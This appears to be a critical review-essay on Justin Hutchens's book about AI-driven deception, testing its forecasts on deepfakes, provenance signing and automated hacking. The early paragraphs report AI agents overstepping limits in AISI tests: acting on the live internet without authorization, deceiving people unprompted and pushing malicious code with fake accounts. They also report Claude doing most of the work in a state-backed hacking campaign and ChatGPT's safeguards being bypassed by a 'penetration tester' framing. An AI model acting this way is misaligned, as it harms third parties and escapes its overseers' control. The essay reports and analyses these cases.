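In November 2025, Anthropic reported a larger case, in which a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used its model Claude to attack about 30 organisations. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the work. People chose the targets and stepped in at perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign. The attackers succeeded in only a few cases, and Claude sometimes reported passwords that did not work.

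That is very different from a novice running other people's attacks, and it happened within two years of the forecast. But it was still a state-backed group using a very productive tool, rather than an automated equivalent of such a group. Humans did a small share of the work, including choosing whom to attack. Hutchens was right about the direction and close on the timing, but the word "fully" was too strong for this case.

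Tests in 2026 showed models taking more initiative. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, gave AI agents hacking exercises and deliberately gave them open internet access. According to SAN's *What is ‘Social Engineering?’*, agents took actions on the live internet that AISI had not authorized in 19 of 122 tests. Seventeen of the 19 involved Mythos, an Anthropic model that was not publicly available at the time.

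One agent submitted malicious code to a real software project and then used several fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer to accept it. Another wrote in Danish to seem more convincing to a Danish-speaking maintainer. The UK's AI minister said the actions failed and AISI stopped them quickly. So these agents did not match an APT either, but they combined the book's two main threats, automated manipulation and automated hacking, in a single attack.

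The agents also deceived people without a malicious person directing them. Hutchens told ITSPmagazine that "it's not the machines that are the problem" but people who misuse them. AISI had asked the agents to complete a technical exercise, and they turned to deception on their own. AISI acknowledges that it had not told them what was off limits, and social engineering is a recognised part of hacking. But Anthropic's and OpenAI's published rules for their models already forbade unprompted deception.

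## Fake media, future risks, proposed defences and the book's reception

The frauds and break-ins in the book's middle chapters need only text. In the chapter *Multimodal Manipulation*, Hutchens turns to models that also handle pictures and sound. A transformer can process any data that developers can split into tokens. For example, a 256-by-256-pixel picture becomes 256 tokens if each token covers a 16-by-16-pixel square.

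Most image generators of 2023 produced pictures by a method called diffusion. Developers add random noise to millions of pictures and train a network to predict the noise. To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise and removes a little of it at each of several dozen steps, guided by the user's description. Anyone could therefore type a sentence and get a plausible photograph of an event that never happened.

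### False pictures and doubted ones

On the morning of 22 May 2023, Twitter accounts spread a picture that seemed to show smoke rising beside the Pentagon. Hutchens told ITSPmagazine that the picture caused a "significant dive" in the stock markets. The Independent's *Fake AI image of Pentagon exploding goes viral on Twitter* reports that the US market had fallen only 0.26 per cent by 10.10, four minutes after an account that posts market news shared the picture, and then recovered. According to The Star's *Fake image of a Pentagon explosion briefly goes viral* (2023), the dip lasted ten minutes.

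Someone with $10,000 in shares would have been down $26 for a few minutes. The picture was also a poor fake. Kertscher, a fact-checker at PolitiFact, notes that it showed part of a rectangular building that was not the Pentagon, and that local authorities refuted the report within 20 minutes. Still, someone who knew when the picture would appear could have made money by betting on the fall. A report from somewhere more remote would also take longer to refute.

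President Ali Bongo of Gabon had a stroke in October 2018 and disappeared from public view, while his government issued vague and sometimes conflicting statements about his health. He reappeared in a New Year's video, moving stiffly. A political rival, Bruno Ben Moubamba, called the video a deepfake, meaning one fabricated or altered with AI, though it was probably genuine. A week after its release, soldiers attempted a coup and failed. Hutchens concludes that the mere knowledge that deepfakes exist set off the insurrection.

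Hutchens's claim that people doubted a real video is well supported. MIT's *Deepfakes have shaken governments abroad* reports that forensic analysis did not show it to be a deepfake, and attributes Bongo's appearance to illness, make-up and cosmetic surgery. But the evidence that this doubt caused the coup attempt is weak. DW's *Gabon foils army coup attempt* (2019) reports that the soldiers said the speech had "reinforced doubts" about Bongo's ability to rule. Mother Jones' *The Bizarre and Terrifying Case of the “Deepfake” Video* (2019) adds that they cited the video's oddness as proof that something was wrong with the president. They could have concluded the same from a genuine video of a sick man.

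Hutchens expects this kind of doubt to polarize societies, because people who can't tell what is real fall back on what they already believe. It also helps liars, since a politician caught on a real recording can now dismiss it as a fake. The law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron had already named this the "liar's dividend."

Some fakes do harm even when nobody believes them. Hutchens mentions deepfake pornography, which can humiliate a schoolgirl even if her classmates know the pictures are false. Lawyers had told him that generated images of child abuse were hard to prosecute when no real child appeared in them. Later, in May 2025, the United States made it a crime to publish intimate images of real people, including AI-generated images, without their consent.

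Hutchens also thought that within five years he might talk to a convincing person on video and then find that the person wasn't real. Within weeks, in early 2024, an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong paid fraudsters about $25 million after a video call with what looked like senior colleagues. Police said the fraudsters had prepared the footage in advance, so the call lacked the unscripted conversation Hutchens had in mind.

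### Disembodiment attacks and flash wars

In a disembodiment attack, an attacker secretly replaces the software that controls a familiar device so that its owner goes on trusting it. Hutchens told Barcode that this works because people assume an intelligence is tied to its body. A person's mind never moves to another body, so people expect a device that looks the same to behave as it did before.

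He demonstrated such an attack during the COVID-19 pandemic, when some hospitals were using Amazon's Alexa speakers instead of the nurse call button. With less than a minute of physical access to a speaker, his team could replace the software that answered requests. If a patient then asked it to tell the nurse they needed medicine, the speaker would ask for their name and Social Security number, supposedly to confirm their identity, and send the answers to the attacker. *DEFCON 29 IoT Village* (Handelman, 2021) lists Hutchens's DEF CON talk about the attack.

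Hutchens listed disembodiment attacks for Barcode under "speculation as to potential future risks", but this one worked on a real device. He did not report trying it on patients, so we don't know how many would have answered. His assumption about trust is plausible. In Wadham College's *“It's not her fault!” Trusting Alexa, Not Amazon*, Ekaterina Hertog and Elizabeth Fetterolf ask why so many people bring Alexa into their homes while distrusting Amazon. People who separate the assistant from its maker may also forget to ask who currently controls it.

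Hutchens speculates that a household robot could play the maid in an "evil maid" attack, the security term for tampering with a computer left in a hotel room. This is less far-fetched than it was in 2023. In September 2025, researchers published a flaw in several robots made by the Chinese company Unitree, including a humanoid, that let a person nearby take full control of them via Bluetooth. Using a hijacked robot to deceive the people who live with it is still a forecast.

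A flash war is a conflict between autonomous weapons that escalates faster than people can understand or stop it. Hutchens takes the idea from flash crashes on the stock market. In the crash of 6 May 2010, an investment fund's program began selling $4.1 billion of stock-index futures. The program sold faster when recent trading volume was higher, and it ignored the price. High-speed trading programs bought the contracts and traded them among themselves. This raised the volume, so the fund's program sold even faster. The Dow Jones index fell by about 9 per cent and regained most of the loss within half an hour.

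Armed drones could form a similar loop and start a war without any person deciding to. Suppose one country's drones mistake a sudden turn by another country's drones for an attack and open fire. The second group automatically fires back, the first country's missile batteries respond, and the exchange continues, with each machine following its rules.

During the 2010 flash crash, the futures exchange paused trading for five seconds, which let prices recover, and the stock exchanges later cancelled thousands of the most absurd trades. Nobody could pause a battle or cancel a missile strike like that. But shares can change hands thousands of times a second, whereas missiles take minutes to arrive and armies run out of them. Border clashes could plausibly escalate too fast for anyone to intervene, but a global war without a single human decision, which Hutchens also considers possible, is much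 harder to imagine.

No flash war has happened, and Hutchens calls the idea theoretical, but weapons that can select and attack targets without a human decision already exist. Governments have discussed these weapons at the United Nations since 2014, but they had not agreed on a treaty by the end of 2025.

### What individuals can do

Hutchens's chapter on remedies is the shortest in the book, at 12 of 294 pages. According to a review by Terry Freedman, who writes about technology in schools, Hutchens considers individual responsibility the most important part of security in the short term. He advises readers to look for distorted text and deformed hands, which can be signs of a fake picture.

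This was reasonable advice in 2023, but such errors were easy to miss even then. Freedman recalls on his website, ICT & Computing in Education, that he didn't notice that one of the people on a book cover had no feet until someone pointed it out, even though he had made the cover with an image generator.

The advice is now less useful because newer generators usually get hands and short texts right. In a 2025 study by Microsoft researchers led by Thomas Roca, more than 12,500 people judged about 287,000 images in an online quiz and were right 62 per cent of the time, not much better than guessing. In another 2025 study, with more than 50,000 participants, Negar Kamali and colleagues at Northwestern University found that fakes were harder to spot if a person had first selected the best ones. A fraudster can also select the best images and discard those with errors such as a sixth finger.

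A deformed hand is still good evidence that a picture is fake, but the absence of such errors is hardly evidence that it is real. If half of the pictures you see are fake, 60 per cent of the fakes contain a visible error, and real photographs contain none, then finding no error lowers the chance that a picture is fake from 50 to 29 per cent. If only 10 per cent of the fakes contain an error, the chance falls only to 47 per cent.

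It is better to check the source, which works even against a flawless fake. People stopped believing the Pentagon report because the local fire department said there had been no explosion, not because they had studied the pixels. Someone who gets an urgent call claiming to be from their bank can hang up and dial the number on their card. Oriyano (2026) argues in *Deceptive Intelligence*, a handbook on AI and social engineering, that people are most vulnerable when haste and authority press them to comply, and recommends training them to verify requests under that pressure.

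### What companies, developers and governments can do

Hutchens recommends that companies using AI adopt the model risk management that banks already practise. He points to SR 11-7, guidance the US Federal Reserve issued in 2011. Under this guidance, banks should test whether a model's design makes sense, compare its predictions with what happens, and have people who did not build the model challenge it. He sees the same ideas in the AI Risk Management Framework, which the US standards agency NIST published in January 2023.

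The NIST framework has four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. For example, a bank that wants a chatbot to answer questions about mortgages would first make someone responsible for it. The bank would then work out whom a wrong answer could hurt, test how often the chatbot gives one, and decide whether to fix, restrict or drop the chatbot. Hutchens wants companies to create dedicated jobs for this work instead of handing it to an IT employee who has three or four other roles. He considers models fairly safe for summarizing a text the user supplies, but much less safe for answering questions from memory, because they make things up.

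All this is sensible, but the frameworks mostly help a company control its own models. They do little to stop a criminal from using a model to phone the accounts department, which is the kind of danger the book describes, and Hutchens concedes that they don't address the risks to society. Requiring two people to approve any change to a supplier's bank details, after calling the supplier on a known number, would do more to prevent the payment fraud he simulated.

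Hutchens puts most of his hope in AI developers, with some hesitation. He told Barcode that OpenAI had built a safety division, but that outsiders could not tell how much of such work was genuine. His doubts proved justified when OpenAI disbanded Superalignment, its best-known safety team, in May 2024, less than a year after forming it. His own hacking demonstration had also shown that ChatGPT's safeguards were weak. ChatGPT refused to help when he called it a hacker, but agreed when he called it a penetration tester.

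Hutchens thinks global partnerships would be critical but has "very little faith" that they will form. He compares the situation of the United States and China to a prisoner's dilemma. Both would be safer if both slowed down. But if China slows down, the United States can win by racing, and if China races, the United States loses by slowing down. China faces the same choice, so both race. The argument assumes that neither side can check what the other is doing and that winning is worth the risk. Inspections or a shared fear of accidents would change these incentives.

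Samad's review for E-International Relations gives a more hopeful account of the book's ending, in which regulation and safeguards can bring the "runaway train" of AI under control. In the interview, Hutchens predicted that China would probably invade Taiwan within a couple of years, partly to cut off the US supply of advanced chips. He said he hoped to be wrong, and China has not invaded so far.

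### Signed provenance

Hutchens's most ambitious proposal concerns provenance, which is verifiable information about where a piece of media came from and how it was made. In 2023, many companies were working on labels for AI-generated content, but he objected that such labels are easy to remove. Anyone can delete a label stored in a file's metadata. A watermark may be hidden in the last binary digit of each pixel's brightness, where a change from 200 to 201 is invisible, but a program can erase it by randomizing these digits without visibly changing the picture.

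If someone removes the label from a fake, it looks like any other unlabelled picture. Hutchens therefore wants every camera and editing program to digitally sign what it produces, so that a missing signature becomes a warning. He models this on the web's certificate authorities, trusted organisations that vouch for the identity of websites.

To sign a photograph, the camera calculates a fingerprint, a number that changes if anyone alters the picture, and combines it with a secret key. If the fingerprint is 4 and the secret key is 7, the camera raises 4 to the power of 7 and divides by 33, and the remainder, 16, is the signature. Anyone can check it with the camera's public key, 3, because 16 to the power of 3 leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 33. If someone alters the picture so that its fingerprint becomes 5, it no longer matches the 4 from the signature. Real systems use far larger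 numbers so that people can't work out the secret key.

The certificate authorities that websites rely on keep their signing keys on servers that outsiders can't reach, but Hutchens concedes that a phone's key is in its owner's hands. An owner who extracts it can sign any fake as a genuine photograph. Manufacturers can make this harder by locking the key inside a special chip, but an attacker may not need the key. In 2025, a photographer found a way to make a Nikon camera sign a picture it had not taken, and Nikon revoked the certificates it had issued. A person can also photograph a fake on a good screen with an unaltered camera, because the signature shows which device recorded the picture, not whether the scene was real.

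The main standard, Content Credentials, comes from a coalition that includes Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC. Hutchens described it as a label for generated media, but it also covers ordinary photographs, and Leica was selling a camera that signed its pictures before his book came out. Phones followed, including Google's Pixel 10 in 2025, which uses a key in a security chip to sign every photograph its camera app takes. The EU's AI Act requires developers to mark synthetic media in a machine-readable form. A 2025 California law requires large platforms to show users provenance information from 2027, and makers of new cameras and phones to offer signing from 2028.

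Most pictures online still have no usable signature, partly because platforms remove signatures from uploads. In October 2025, the Washington Post uploaded an AI-generated video with Content Credentials to eight social media services, and only YouTube gave viewers any indication that it was not real.

This matters because Hutchens's scheme needs nearly everyone to take part. If fake and genuine pictures are equally common and 10 per cent of the genuine ones carry a signature, an unsigned picture has a 53 per cent chance of being fake. If 95 per cent of them do, that chance rises to 95 per cent. Until nearly all genuine pictures are signed, signatures will mainly help people who want to prove that their own pictures are real, such as news agencies. Universal signing would also have a drawback, since a witness who films police violence may have good reasons not to leave a trail back to their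 phone. The standard lets people sign without giving their names, but viewers might come to distrust anyone who opts out.

### Reception

The book seems to have drawn few published reviews. The most substantial, by Abdul Samad, appeared in E-International Relations in March 2024. Samad found the book engaging, easy to follow and timely, but criticized it for considering only what malicious people might do with language models. Samad thought a more balanced book would have covered the models' uses in healthcare, education, customer service and industry.

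Hutchens acknowledges these benefits. He told ITSPmagazine that AI is a "double-edged sword" and that he uses it to speed up his own work. He told Barcode that models can help defenders search criminal forums for threats to a particular company, summarize the records of a security incident, and turn a description of past incidents into automated instructions for handling the next one.

Samad's criticism is only partly fair, because a book about weaponized AI doesn't need a chapter on customer service. But it should cover defensive uses, since they affect how much damage the attacks will do. Hutchens believes that attackers will keep the advantage because they have to find only one way in. Their job is easier, but defensive tools still make a large difference. If a company has 100 independent weak points, each with a 1 per cent chance of failing, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least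 one fails. If AI tools halve the risk at each point, that chance drops to 39 per cent.

Freedman's review first appeared in the British magazine Teach Secondary and focuses on what pupils should learn. He calls the book "highly readable" and wants schools to teach strategies for avoiding deception. He also highlights a college that used ChatGPT to write a letter of condolence after a mass shooting and left in a line disclosing its use. Neither reviewer questions Hutchens's demonstrations or asks how often they would succeed against real people.

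Security podcasts gave Hutchens more attention, but they did not examine the book critically. Sean Martin, who interviewed him for ITSPmagazine, which also carries Hutchens's own podcast, ended by saying that he would read the book. Barcode's host, Chris Glanden, called it "a phenomenal read" and did not challenge its claims. Hutchens was already a regular speaker before he wrote it. CYBR.HAK.CAST's *Slop Squatting with Justin “Hutch” Hutchens* links to four of his talks at the Houston security conference HOU.SEC.CON, three of them from 2019 to 2022.

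Other writers have since published books on the same subject. Carpenter's *FAIK* (2025), also from Wiley, covers deepfakes, scams and Carpenter's own AI "scambots". About a third of its main text is on defence, compared with 4 per cent of Hutchens's book, and its introduction does not mention Hutchens. Oriyano's handbook also discusses machines that exploit human habits. The overlap is not evidence that either author drew on *The Language of Deception*.
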